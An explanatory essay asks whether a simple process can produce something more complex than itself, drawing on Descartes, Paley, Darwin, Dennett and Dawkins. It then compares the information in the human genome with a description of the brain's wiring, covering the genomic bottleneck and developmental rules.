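# Can a simple process build something more complex than itself? The argument and the case of DNA and the human brain

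## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The idea that nothing can produce something more complex than itself has a long history in philosophy and theology, and still appears in arguments about evolution and computers. Many people who accept it also believe that a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes. DNA is the usual counterexample to both. The human genome would fit on a memory stick, yet a fertilised egg that carries it can grow into a person whose brain connections would take hundreds of large hard drives to list.

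The two beliefs need separate names, because people run them together and because one could be true and the other false. The *complexity claim* is that a process cannot produce anything more complex than itself. The *intelligence claim* is that a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes. The argument that joins them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A process cannot produce anything more complex than itself (the complexity claim).
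2. If one thing is more intelligent than another, it is also more complex.
3. Therefore, a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes (the intelligence claim).

The conclusion follows, provided we can rank a maker against its product. Suppose a maker produced something more intelligent than itself. By premise 2, the product would also be more complex than the maker, which premise 1 rules out. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the premises.

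Theologians have used this conclusion to argue that human minds must have a maker at least as intelligent as a human being. Sceptics about machine intelligence have used it to argue that the intelligence of human programmers limits what their programs could ever do. Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing are usually presented as opponents in this second dispute.

Premise 2 gets the least attention of the three lines, and it is far from obvious. A hurricane has vastly more moving molecules than a honeybee, but the bee is more intelligent, so the premise is false on at least one meaning of "complex". The intelligence claim does not need this premise, though. Someone with no view about complexity might still hold the claim because making a thing seems to require understanding it, and several of the writers discussed below come close to this position.

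### Bits, genomes and the word "complex"

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. Eight bits make a byte. A *genome* is the complete DNA sequence of an organism. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Each position in the sequence is therefore one of four options and carries at most two bits.

A *neuron* is a nerve cell, which receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A *synapse* is a junction through which one neuron passes signals to another. Comparisons between genome and brain usually count connections rather than cells, because what a brain can do depends heavily on which neurons connect to which.

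"Complex" is harder to define, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning is used. One meaning is that a thing has many parts. A grain of table salt is complex in this sense, since it contains roughly a billion billion atoms. But the atoms alternate in a regular grid that a couple of sentences can describe, so the grain is simple under a second meaning, the length of the shortest description that fully specifies the thing. A record of a million coin tosses is complex in this second sense, because there is almost certainly no shorter way to specify the record than to write it out. A third meaning is the amount of work it takes to produce the thing. The coin-toss record is simple in this sense, because a computer can generate one in an instant. The first trillion digits of pi are complex in this sense even though their description is very short, because a brief program can print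 them but must do a lot of calculation first.

Whether the complexity claim is true depends on which meaning of "complex" is used. If it means having many parts, the claim is false. An acorn becomes an oak with far more cells, built from carbon dioxide, water and minerals, and no defender of the argument would want to deny this. The question is more serious if "complex" refers to the description a thing needs or the work it takes to produce, and mathematicians have defined both notions precisely enough to study them.

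### Descartes: no more in the effect than in the cause

René Descartes gave the underlying intuition its best-known philosophical form in 1641. In the third of his *Meditations*, he claimed that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He reasoned that an effect must get its reality from its cause, and a cause cannot give what it does not have, so anything extra in the effect would have come from nothing.

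Descartes then applied the principle to ideas. He thought that whatever an idea represents must really exist in the idea's ultimate cause. He found in his own mind the idea of an infinite, all-knowing and all-powerful being. Because he was finite and full of doubts, he concluded that he could not have been the source of this idea, and that God must exist.

In this argument, "reality" comes in degrees. God, as an infinite substance, has more of it than a finite substance, such as a stone or a human mind. A finite substance has more than a mode, which is a state or property of a substance, such as its shape. A pebble and a large animal therefore have the same degree of reality, even though the animal has many more parts. So Descartes's principle is not the claim about complexity, and people who cite it as that claim are reading something into it.

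Descartes comes closer to the argument later in the same Meditation. He asks what produced him and answers that the cause of a thinking thing must itself be a thinking thing, which is most of the claim about intelligence. He says his parents arranged some matter in a suitable way but did not make the mind that came to inhabit it. Biologists' discoveries about how bodies grow will do little to persuade a reader who shares this view of the mind.

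Descartes comes closest to the complexity claim in an exchange with Caterus, a Dutch theologian, in *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (quoted here from Jonathan Bennett's 2006 version in modernised English). Suppose, Descartes wrote, that someone has the idea of a highly intricate machine. He may have seen such a machine, know a great deal of mechanics, or be clever enough to have invented it without training. Whatever the explanation, Descartes argued, all the intricacy in the idea must also be present in its cause, "either straightforwardly or in a higher form".

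Descartes needed the phrase "in a higher form" because God can cause the idea of a triangle without being triangular. An inventor likewise contains no gears, so he must contain the machine's intricacy in some other way, presumably as the ability to think it up. But if the ability to produce a thing counts as containing it in a higher form, the principle can never fail, since every cause can produce its own effects. We then can't use the principle to work out how complex a cause has to be.

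Marin Mersenne, a French friar who was the main author of the Second Objections, put a counterexample from nature to Descartes. Flies, other animals and plants come from sun, rain and earth, he wrote, and none of these is alive. Life is a nobler thing than mere bodily existence. So here are effects that contain something their causes lacked. (Educated people at the time commonly believed that flies could arise from mud or rotting matter.)

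Descartes replied that animals have no reason, so either they have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and the example does not count against his principle, or they do have one, and sun, rain and earth cannot be their whole cause. He added that it would be irrational to give up a self-evident principle just because one had failed to find all the causes of a fly.

Neither half of this helps the complexity claim much. The first half fits Descartes's view that an animal is an elaborate machine, and it allows such machines to arise from mud as long as they add no new perfection. The second half protects the principle by assuming an undiscovered cause whenever the known causes seem inadequate. A defender can always do that, so no observation could count against the principle.

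The same objections contain a less famous point that looks more modern. Mersenne suggested that a person could take the modest perfection he finds in himself and keep adding to it, as one adds number to number, until he arrived at the idea of a perfect being. A limited mind would then reach something far beyond itself by repeating one simple step. Descartes accepted that people can go on counting past any number they have thought of. He took this as further evidence for his side, because he thought the power to conceive of a number larger than any one can think of must have come from a more perfect being. He had no proof of this that did not rely on the principle in dispute.

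### Is the animal already in the egg?

Hatching eggs raised the same question for naturalists as Mersenne's flies. A newly laid hen's egg contains nothing that looks like a chick, but about three weeks later a chick comes out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* (2022) traces two long traditions of explanation. According to *preformation*, the organism is already formed in some way at the beginning, and development is mostly growth. According to *epigenesis*, development begins with unformed material, and form arises step by step.

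Aristotle, an epigenesist, observed that the heart and other parts of chick embryos appeared gradually. He explained this by a soul, an internal source of motion that guided the material towards its proper form. Eighteenth-century materialists could not use this explanation because they held that only matter in motion exists, and they did not see how matter in motion could arrange itself into a working heart. This pushed them towards preformation, the view that form must be there from the start because it cannot come from the formless.

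Some took the idea literally. In 1694 Nicolaas Hartsoeker produced an image of a tiny man inside a sperm, and "spermists" argued with "ovists", who put the preformed organism in the egg. The view has the awkward consequence that the tiny man, if complete, must carry the germs of his own children, and they of theirs, for every generation to come. Still, a consistent believer in the complexity claim should have expected this, since the claim requires all the adult's organisation to exist somewhere beforehand.

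Closer observation of embryos did not settle the dispute. Caspar Friedrich Wolff and Charles Bonnet both studied developing chicks and largely agreed about what they saw, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet Wolff concluded that form emerges gradually, while Bonnet concluded that it had been present from the start.

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux took frog eggs that had divided once and killed one of the two cells with a hot needle. The surviving cell developed into what he took to be half an embryo, the result he had expected if each cell was already set to make a particular part of the body. A few years later Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, expecting to confirm Roux's result. The next morning he found two whole embryos swimming about, each half the normal size.

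Driesch's result is hard to reconcile with a miniature animal in the egg, or with any fixed division of the egg into future parts, because half of either should produce half an animal. Roux held to his view and proposed that each cell keeps a reserve of hereditary material from which it can rebuild the whole animal. His guess had some merit, since nearly every cell of an animal does carry the complete genome. Driesch at first explained his embryos in purely material terms, but he later turned to vitalism, the belief in a life force beyond ordinary matter.

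By then August Weismann had given preformation a subtler form. In 1892 he proposed that chromosomes carry particles he called determinants, each responsible for some character of the organism, and that cell division distributes them to the right places. Two years later Oscar Hertwig complained that Weismann had only moved the problem to an invisible region where nobody could investigate it. Hertwig thought that cells become different through their effects on one another, so the body's organisation builds up during development and no inventory of it exists at the start.

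The discovery of genes did not quite decide between them. If genes control development, the organism is in a sense predetermined from the beginning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts gene-based accounts as preformationist for this reason. But a genome is not a miniature animal, and no part of it is a miniature heart. Someone who says that the adult's complexity was "already in the DNA" has to explain what "in" means, much as Descartes did with his "higher form".

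### Paley, Darwin and a complaint about ignorance

Embryologists asked how a single organism acquires its form, whereas the English clergyman William Paley asked how such forms arose in the first place. In his *Natural Theology* of 1802, he compared living things with a watch. He argued that anyone who finds a watch infers a watchmaker, and that the parts of an eye suit their purpose at least as well as the parts of a watch. *Teleonomy*, a paper on the idea of purpose in biology, notes Paley's strong conclusion that only an intelligent creator could explain the appearance of purpose in nature.

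Paley also considered a watch that could make other watches, and argued that it would only increase our admiration for whoever had designed the first one. An organism that builds its offspring from a genome is rather like this watch, and Paley would have asked where the genome came from.

Paley's argument is related to the intelligence claim. He held that the maker must have foresight and understanding, even when the product, such as an eye, has no intelligence. He did not need to assume that the maker has more parts than the watch or takes longer to describe.

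Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied the other cause that Paley thought impossible. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and some of those affect which organisms survive and reproduce. Over many generations, useful arrangements accumulate without anyone planning them. Darwin's theory directly challenged Paley's word "necessary". To do this, it only had to show that a process without foresight could produce such arrangements, not that no designer exists.

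In 1868, a critic named MacKenzie saw what Darwin's theory implied and was appalled. He wrote that it put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". Its fundamental principle, he said, was that even a flawless machine can come from something that does not know how to build one. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reprints the passage and takes its title from MacKenzie's complaint.

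Dennett thinks this is a fair summary of Darwin, and that MacKenzie's only mistake was to find it absurd. Dennett calls the older view the "trickle-down theory of creation", in which everything is the work of something more exalted than itself, with God at the top. Darwin replaced it with a "bubble-up" theory, in which design accumulates from the simplest self-copying things upwards. Critics have kept looking for what Dennett calls a skyhook, a feature of life that no gradual process could have reached. Dennett says they keep finding cranes instead, which are ordinary products of evolution, such as sex or language, that make further evolution more efficient.

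Dennett opposes the view he labels "trickle-down", but the label does capture how the intuition feels to people who hold it. The two claims get mixed up because "exalted" can mean more complex, more intelligent or better, and people who picture creation as a ladder seldom ask which. MacKenzie's own complaint is about knowledge. In the passage Dennett reprints, MacKenzie expresses disbelief that ignorance could take the place of wisdom, but doesn't identify any point at which Darwin's process would have to fail.

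### Dawkins turns the premise around

Even Richard Dawkins, the biologist who defended Darwin in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), uses something like the complexity claim. He agrees with Paley that eyes and telescopes both need explaining. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* describes his view that people with foresight made the telescope, while natural selection, which has no foresight, made the eye.

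But Dawkins also argues, there and in *The God Delusion* (2006), that a God able to design living things would have to be at least as complex as they are. Appealing to God therefore explains one complex thing by assuming another, and leaves us with more to explain.

Dawkins restricts the premise to makers who work by deliberate design, presumably because he thinks a designer must have the whole design in mind. He exempts natural selection, which works through many small steps without planning. The restricted premise is more plausible than the general one, but still open to doubt. A designer who knew a short rule for growing a complicated thing would not need to picture every detail of the result. Some programmers are in this position when their programs surprise them.

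Theologians usually reply that God is simple. In the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, God has no parts. Alvin Plantinga uses this against Dawkins, arguing that if complexity depends on how parts are arranged, a being without parts cannot be complex. Richard Swinburne argues instead that a single being with unlimited power and knowledge is a simple hypothesis, because it can be stated briefly and sets no arbitrary limits. Dawkins answers that a mind keeping track of every particle in the universe could not be simple.

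Plantinga, Swinburne and Dawkins are partly talking past one another because they mean different things by "complex". Plantinga counts parts, Swinburne measures something like the length of a description, and Dawkins considers how much God's mind would have to contain. This ambiguity is as much a problem for the atheist's version of the premise as for the theologian's.

### The DNA counterexample

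The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each comes to less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and a list of which neuron connects to which would take up hundreds of thousands of times as much space. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, puts the ratio at a million. Yet the small genome guides the growth of the large brain. If the genome is the maker, and if "complex" means taking many bits to list, then premise 1, the complexity claim, is false. The example also counts directly against the conclusion, because DNA understands nothing but guides the growth of a human being who understands things. It does not challenge premise 2. A defender of the argument can dispute both assumptions, since a brain needs more than DNA to grow, and something that takes many bits to list may still have a short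 description.

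## How much smaller is the genome than a description of the brain?

The DNA counterexample depends on how large the genome is compared with a description of the brain. The genome's size is easier to work out, because geneticists have now read essentially all of it. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) filled in the last 8% in *The complete sequence of a human genome*. Most of that 8% was repetitive DNA that earlier projects could not piece together. The 2022 sequence has 3,054,815,472 letters. It comes from a cell line without a Y chromosome, which would add roughly 60 million more.

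DNA has two strands, and geneticists usually measure its length in *base pairs*, each a letter on one strand and its partner on the other. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so the partner adds no information. At two bits a pair, the human genome's 3.1 billion or so pairs come to about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, puts the upper limit at about a gigabyte, which he compares to an hour or so of streaming video.

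Most human cells contain two copies of the genome, one from each parent. The copies are nearly identical, so it is enough to store one and a list of the places where the other differs. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, note that a program that can refer to one human genome can store another in about 4 megabytes. The second copy therefore adds less than 1% to the figure.

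### Repeats, and DNA that does nothing

The genome can hold at most 775 megabytes of information, and it contains less than that because much of its sequence is repetitive. Repeats make up 54% of the sequence that Nurk and colleagues assembled. Most are the remains of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places in the genome.

The genome compresses poorly for something so repetitive. According to Silva and colleagues, a program with no other genome to refer to gets a human genome down to about 580 megabytes, or roughly 1.5 bits per letter instead of two. This is because most of the repeats are very old. Each copy has picked up its own mutations over millions of years, and a program that must reproduce the sequence exactly has to record them all.

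Most of those mutations make no difference to the person who carries them, so we could reduce the figure much further by counting only the DNA that has a function. Biologists disagree about how much DNA that is, largely because they disagree about what counts as a function.

The highest well-known estimate of how much of the human genome is functional comes from ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a large consortium that tested DNA for biochemical activity, such as whether cells copy a stretch of it into RNA or whether proteins attach to it. About 80% of the genome showed activity in at least one test. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, object that this makes "function" depend on which experiments researchers choose and where they set the statistical cut-offs. They also doubt that being copied into RNA is enough to show function, because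 cells copy many stretches inside genes only to cut them out before making a protein.

Rands and colleagues looked for the effects of natural selection instead. Mutations in DNA that matters tend to do harm, and the animals that carry them leave fewer descendants, so this DNA changes more slowly than DNA that doesn't matter. The team lined up pairs of mammal genomes and measured the distances between places where one had gained or lost letters relative to the other. In DNA that selection doesn't preserve, these changes fall more or less at random, so long stretches without them should be rare. Real genomes have many more long stretches than chance predicts, and the size of the excess gives an estimate of how much DNA selection has preserved.

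They estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is under selection, with a range from 7.1% to 9.2%. Only 2.2% had stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. Protein-coding DNA is very stable, but about half of the functional DNA outside it has appeared or disappeared in the last 130 million years or so. Comparisons between distantly related species will therefore miss much of the functional DNA.

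The Zoonomia project later compared 240 species of mammal. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) scored how much each position in the genome had changed, using ancient repeats to estimate how much change to expect without selection. They concluded that selection has preserved at least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the human genome. They could identify 101 million of these letters individually and inferred the rest from the overall statistics.

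Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, points out that this total is about a third higher than the 2014 total, to which he contributed. He also uses the Zoonomia results to criticise the broad definition of function. The project examined 15.6 million sites where proteins that can switch genes on or off attach to DNA, and 88% showed no sign of conservation. Ponting infers that such attachment rarely affects a gene's activity.

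Comparisons across all mammals can still miss DNA that became useful recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports regulatory DNA that selection has preserved specifically in primates, and finds signs that selection still acts on it in living people. I expect such discoveries to raise the estimate somewhat, but 80% seems too high. A child is born with about 60 or 70 single-letter mutations that neither parent carries. If the exact letter mattered at 80% of positions, about 50 of these could do harm, compared with six or seven at 10%. With 50 in every generation, it would be hard for selection to remove the damage as fast as it built up.

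The dispute matters less for the complexity claim than for genetics. Some DNA may be useful only because it keeps two other stretches a certain distance apart. It has a function, but almost any letters would serve, so a description of the genome could leave them out. The complexity claim depends on the number of positions where the letter makes a difference, which studies of selection come closer to measuring. At two bits a letter, the estimate of 8.2% comes to about 63 megabytes and the estimate of 10.7% to about 83. Even ENCODE's share would be only 620 megabytes.

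### Why genome size is a poor guide to complexity

More complex organisms do not necessarily have longer genomes. The human genome is about average in length for a mammal, and Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, while a pufferfish, which has a backbone, a brain and most of the same organs as we do, has about an eighth as much. Biologists call this mismatch the *C-value paradox*, where the C-value is the amount of DNA in one copy of a genome.

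Transposable elements explain much of the difference in genome size between species. They multiply in some lineages and hardly at all in others, and some species lose surplus DNA faster than others do. Plants in particular sometimes duplicate their whole genome in one step. Duplicated DNA makes a genome longer but, like a second copy of a book, adds almost nothing to a description of the contents.

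Counting genes does not help much either. Nurk and colleagues list 19,969 human genes that probably code for proteins. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, has roughly the same number. The difference between the two bodies must depend heavily on when and where cells use their genes, and some of the DNA that controls this lies outside the protein-coding parts. Christmas and colleagues found that 80% of the individual DNA letters they could identify as conserved are also outside those parts.

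Zador also argues from the size of the lungfish genome that nothing forced ours to be so small, and that its small size may even be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over detailed instructions. He may be right, but the lungfish is weak evidence because most of its extra DNA is repetitive. The lungfish shows that cells can carry an enormous amount of DNA, but not that selection could keep forty times as much *functional* DNA free of harmful mutations.

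### Listing the brain's connections

The size of a description of the brain is harder to state because it depends on what we choose to describe. The usual choice is the *connectome*, the full list of which neurons connect to which. Nobody has mapped a whole human connectome at the level of single synapses, but we can calculate how much space the list would need.

Give every neuron a number. Then go through the neurons in order and, for each synapse a neuron makes, write down the number of the neuron on the other side. Picking out one of *N* neurons takes log₂ *N* bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates. The whole list therefore needs

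(number of synapses) × log₂(number of neurons) bits.

For 86 billion neurons, log₂ *N* is about 36.3. With 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the total is about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes, which is nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. If we count only 8.2% of the genome, the ratio rises to about 7 million.

We can shorten the list a little without knowing anything about brains, because the order in which it gives a neuron's targets carries no information. With about 1,160 synapses per neuron, a format that ignores the order reduces the list from 36 bits to about 28 bits per synapse. The total falls to roughly 345 terabytes, which hardly changes the gap between the list and the genome.

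The list also leaves out the strength of each synapse. Zador allows "a few extra bits" per synapse for this, and adds that synapses are noisy enough that their strengths may not need to be very exact. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and estimated that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Storing that much for every synapse in a human brain would add about 60 terabytes, so most of the description would still be used to specify where the connections are.

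Published estimates of the gap differ, mainly because nobody has a precise count of human synapses. Zador rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small, although his figures give a factor closer to 600,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections in just the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold.

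*On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (Crosscombe and Sato, 2023) assumes 7,000 synapses per neuron and arrives at a much larger figure of 4.6 petabytes, or 4,600 terabytes. The formula above gives only about 2.7 petabytes for the same counts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even by the lowest estimate, the list is at least a hundred thousand times too long for the genome. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

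### A worm, a fly and a person

The mismatch does not exist in every animal. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has about 100 million letters. The fruit fly falls in between. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the fly's genome has about 180 million letters. The same formula gives these results:

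| | Roundworm | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 139,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 50 million | 100 trillion |
| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 17.1 | 36.3 |
| Wiring list | 7 kilobytes | 107 megabytes | 450 terabytes |
| Genome capacity | 25 megabytes | 45 megabytes | 775 megabytes |
| Wiring list ÷ genome | 0.0003 | 2.4 | 590,000 |

From worm to human, the genome grows about thirtyfold, while the wiring list grows about 60 billionfold.

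The worm's genome could hold its wiring list more than 3,000 times over. Shuvaev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a grid with one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of neurons. For 302 neurons, the grid needs about 90,000 bits, and the genome has room for 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if the genome fixed most of it. But a genome with room for a wiring list does not necessarily contain one, and the worm's cells might follow general rules too.

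For the fly, the genome and a description of the brain are close enough in size that which is larger depends on how we count connections. Fly neurons often make several synapses onto the same partner, and the formula counts each one separately. Only around 3 million pairs of neurons share five or more synapses. Listing each of these pairs once, with its number of synapses, would take about 10 megabytes, which fits easily in the genome. However, this list would leave out the weakest connections, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the fly.

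The human genome cannot individually specify the targets of most synapses in the brain. Even if every letter of the genome did nothing but specify connections, there would be only one bit for every 16,000 synapses, and it takes one bit to specify which of just two possible targets a single synapse connects to.

### Two early estimates, and what Elsasser made of the gap

Scientists noticed this problem before they could read DNA. In a 1953 essay, published the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA, the physicist Sidney Dancoff and the radiologist Henry Quastler tried to measure the information in a human being. They calculated that specifying the type and position of every atom in a body would take about 2 × 10²⁸ bits, and that specifying molecules instead would take about 5 × 10²⁵.

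Dancoff and Quastler thought an egg could contain less information than that. Atoms in a body move around constantly and the body survives, so most of those bits describe unimportant details. They guessed that the essential complexity of a person lies between 10⁵ and 10¹² bits, and gave the same range for a single cell. The range is so wide that it is barely an estimate, but it includes the modern figure for the genome, and they had seen that the answer depends on which details matter.

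The physicist Walter Elsasser took the gap much more seriously. In *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958), he put the old dispute between preformation and epigenesis in numerical terms. He argued that a fertilised egg is too small to store the information needed to specify the adult. If known physical processes cannot create the adult's organisation either, something else must account for it. He proposed that living things follow "biotonic" laws, which would be compatible with physics but impossible to derive from it.

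His argument applies the complexity claim to a real case. He kept the claim by assuming an undiscovered cause, as Descartes did when Mersenne raised the example of flies.

Posfai makes a more recent argument from the same gap in *An Exploration of Feasibility of Computing the Connectome*. He calculates that the connectome needs at least a million times more data than the founding cell can encode. He immediately concludes that the brain's complexity must come mainly from outside the cell, and he looks for its source in sensory input. That is far more plausible than a new kind of law. But both arguments mistakenly treat the length of a full list as the amount of information that something has to supply.

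### Why the list is only an upper bound

The length of a description depends on its format as well as on the thing described. Recording the human connectome in the yes-or-no grid that works well for the worm would take about 7 × 10²¹ bits, some two million times as many as the wiring list, because nearly every entry would be a "no". The list is shorter just because it leaves out the connections that do not exist, and a better format might shorten the description much further.

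In a hypothetical brain, 86 billion neurons sit on a flat grid and each connects to its four nearest neighbours. A list of all the connections would take about 1.6 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the capacity of our genome. Yet the first sentence of this paragraph describes the wiring almost completely, and Shuvaev and colleagues use the same rule to show that a short instruction can specify a network of any size. Elsasser's argument would imply that nothing as small as an egg could specify this brain.

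Real brains are much less regular than a grid, but they are not random. According to Zador, neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit with small variations. If so, a description could give the circuit once and then list only the variations. Nobody knows how much shorter this would make the description, because nobody has the full connectome to try it on.

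The list is also too long because it specifies one particular brain, whereas an animal only needs a brain that works. If there are *W* possible wirings and *A* of them would work acceptably, it takes log₂ *W* bits to pick out one exact wiring, but only log₂(*W* ÷ *A*) bits to narrow the options to the acceptable ones. For example, if every synapse could land on any of a thousand nearby neurons without doing harm, each would need about ten fewer bits.

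Removing ten of the 36 bits would still leave the list at about 330 terabytes, so this much tolerance would not close the gap by itself. We don't know how much tolerance a human brain has, but it must be considerable, since people whose brains are wired very differently in detail can all see, walk and talk.

The shortest adequate description of the wiring is at most 450 terabytes, the size of the complete list, and may be far shorter. This limit doesn't cover everything in a brain, since a wiring list leaves out the types of neuron and the chemistry inside them. Nobody knows how short the shortest description of a working brain would be, so the calculation shows only that the genome cannot contain the list, not that it is too small to specify a working brain.

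### Kurzweil's 23 million bytes

Ray Kurzweil's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Elsasser's. In the Edge essay, he says that the genome's 800 million bytes contain only 23 million bytes of useful information once the redundancies are removed, which is less than the size of Microsoft Word. He argues that because a genome that small can give rise to a brain, the brain's initial design cannot be extremely complex. The genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves, and a person's experience further shapes the brain's connections.

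Kurzweil's figure of 23 million bytes does not follow from removing redundancy, the reason he gives. Compression programs remove redundancy, and the result that Silva and colleagues cite is 580 megabytes, about 25 times as much. Getting close to Kurzweil's number requires discarding DNA that seems to have no function. Christmas and colleagues could individually identify 101 million letters as conserved, which come to about 25 megabytes, but this count is deliberately strict, and their minimum for all conserved DNA is more than three times as large. Kurzweil's estimate is probably too low by a factor of a few, which would not matter much to an argument that only needs the genome to be small.

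The biologist P. Z. Myers raised a more serious objection after Kurzweil repeated the argument in a 2010 talk, this time with 25 million bytes for the brain, which Kurzweil equated with a million lines of code. Myers argued on his blog, *Pharyngula*, that the length of the sequence is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand. DNA affects the brain through proteins, which have to fold into shape and interact inside cells, and through the signals that billions of cells exchange as they grow. DNA contains no readable plan of the brain, so anyone who wanted to get from the sequence to the brain would have to work all of this out.

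Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from its DNA. He expected researchers to learn how the brain works by studying it directly, region by region, as he had said in the earlier essay. He was using the genome only to set an upper limit on how much design information the brain starts with.

Myers is right that a short description can be very hard to understand. One of Zador's own examples is "Given the rules of Go, find the network that plays as well as possible." This line specifies the network completely, but finding the network takes an enormous amount of computation, and the line doesn't show how the network will choose its moves. The first trillion digits of pi are complex in the same way, and the brain could be too. So a small genome is no reason to expect that we will understand the brain soon. The comparison to a million lines of code is misleading because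 programmers write most code so that other people can follow it.

Kurzweil's narrower point, that the genome limits the design information a brain starts with, is harder to dismiss. But it assumes the genome is the only source of that information. Myers did not accept this, because DNA can do nothing without a cell to read it.

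## How can a short genome wire a large brain?

The human genome is far too small to hold a blueprint of every connection in the brain. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015) argue in *Beyond Molecular Codes* that such a blueprint would explain very little even if it fitted. It would be as complex as the wiring itself, so we would have to explain where the blueprint came from. They compare this to explaining the origin of life on Earth by saying that life arrived from another planet, which leaves open how it began there.

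Believers in preformation had the same difficulty, since the tiny man they imagined in the sperm also had to be explained. The regress ends only if growth starts from something simpler than its result, which the complexity claim rules out.

Neuroscientists have often pictured a system of addresses instead. If every neuron carried its own combination of surface proteins, and every *axon* (the long fibre through which a neuron sends its signals) carried a matching combination, each axon could grow until it reached the neuron it matched. Cells can make enough combinations, but something has to put the right proteins on the right cell at the right time, and Hassan and Hiesinger argue that this problem is about as complex as the wiring itself. Their objection holds for addresses assigned one by one, but it does not rule out a simple process that gives each cell an address as a by-product.

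### A recipe instead of a description

Dancoff and Quastler's estimate and Elsasser's argument both started from a description of the finished body. In 1965, Michael Apter and the biologist Lewis Wolpert replied that an egg does not need to contain such a description because it contains instructions for making the body, which can be much shorter. Wolpert later illustrated the point with origami. Explaining how to fold a sheet of paper into a bird takes a few lines, while describing the finished bird with the position of every crease takes far more and would be little help to anyone trying to make one.

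In *The Concept of Information in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Maynard Smith (2000) recalls making the mistake himself. Around 1960, he wanted to measure how much information it takes to specify an animal's form. He imagined black-and-white images of identical twins. If the pixels were tiny, the images would differ, so he would enlarge the pixels until the images matched. The number of pixels would then give the amount of information needed to specify what the twins have in common.

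He saw the flaw when he thought about simpler pictures. A black circle on a white background has as many pixels as a pattern of random dots, yet a one-line formula specifies the circle. Genes don't even need to contain the formula, because ordinary physical processes produce many simple shapes. A drop of oil in water, for example, becomes round by itself. He concluded that the genome is "a recipe, not a blueprint", because it only has to set a few quantities, such as the rates of chemical reactions.

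This removes the apparent paradox in the gap between the genome and the wiring list, but it does not prove that a short recipe for a brain exists. A brain might have been as irregular as a record of coin tosses. The reply therefore needs biological evidence of actual rules that growing cells follow. A *developmental rule* is a local instruction, such as "avoid your own branches", that replaces a list of final connections.

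### How cells become different and find their partners

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genome, so cells become different by using different genes. Some genes code for proteins that attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off, and those genes may control others in turn. Twenty regulatory genes can be on or off in more than a million combinations, so a modest number of them can define many cell types.

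Maynard Smith describes a 1995 experiment in which Georg Halder and colleagues put the mouse version of a gene called *eyeless* into fruit flies. When they activated it in a developing leg, an eye grew there. It was a fly's eye, not a mouse's, so the gene can't contain a plan of an eye. It switches on the genes that the fly already uses to make one. Regulatory genes affect wiring too. According to *Orthodenticle Is Required for the Expression of Principal Recognition Molecules*, cells in the fly's retina can't make some of the molecules that guide their axons unless one such gene is active.

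A computer simulation gives some idea of how much of a recipe goes into making cell types. *An instruction language for self-construction in the context of neural networks* defines 11 basic actions, such as moving, dividing, branching and releasing a chemical, and combines them into 17 small programs. A single simulated cell containing these programs divided into 89 cells, which settled into three layers and grew connections. About 60% of the code produced the three types of cell, and only 40% produced their branches. The branches look far more complicated, but the code for them is shorter because it specifies how to grow branches of a certain kind and not where each one goes. However, the simulated environment already contained chemical markers for the three layers, so the cells did not have to create that part of the pattern.

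Chemicals also guide axons over longer distances. The tip of a growing axon, called a *growth cone*, can detect certain chemicals and turn towards or away from them. A chemical whose concentration changes steadily across a region can guide thousands of axons at once.

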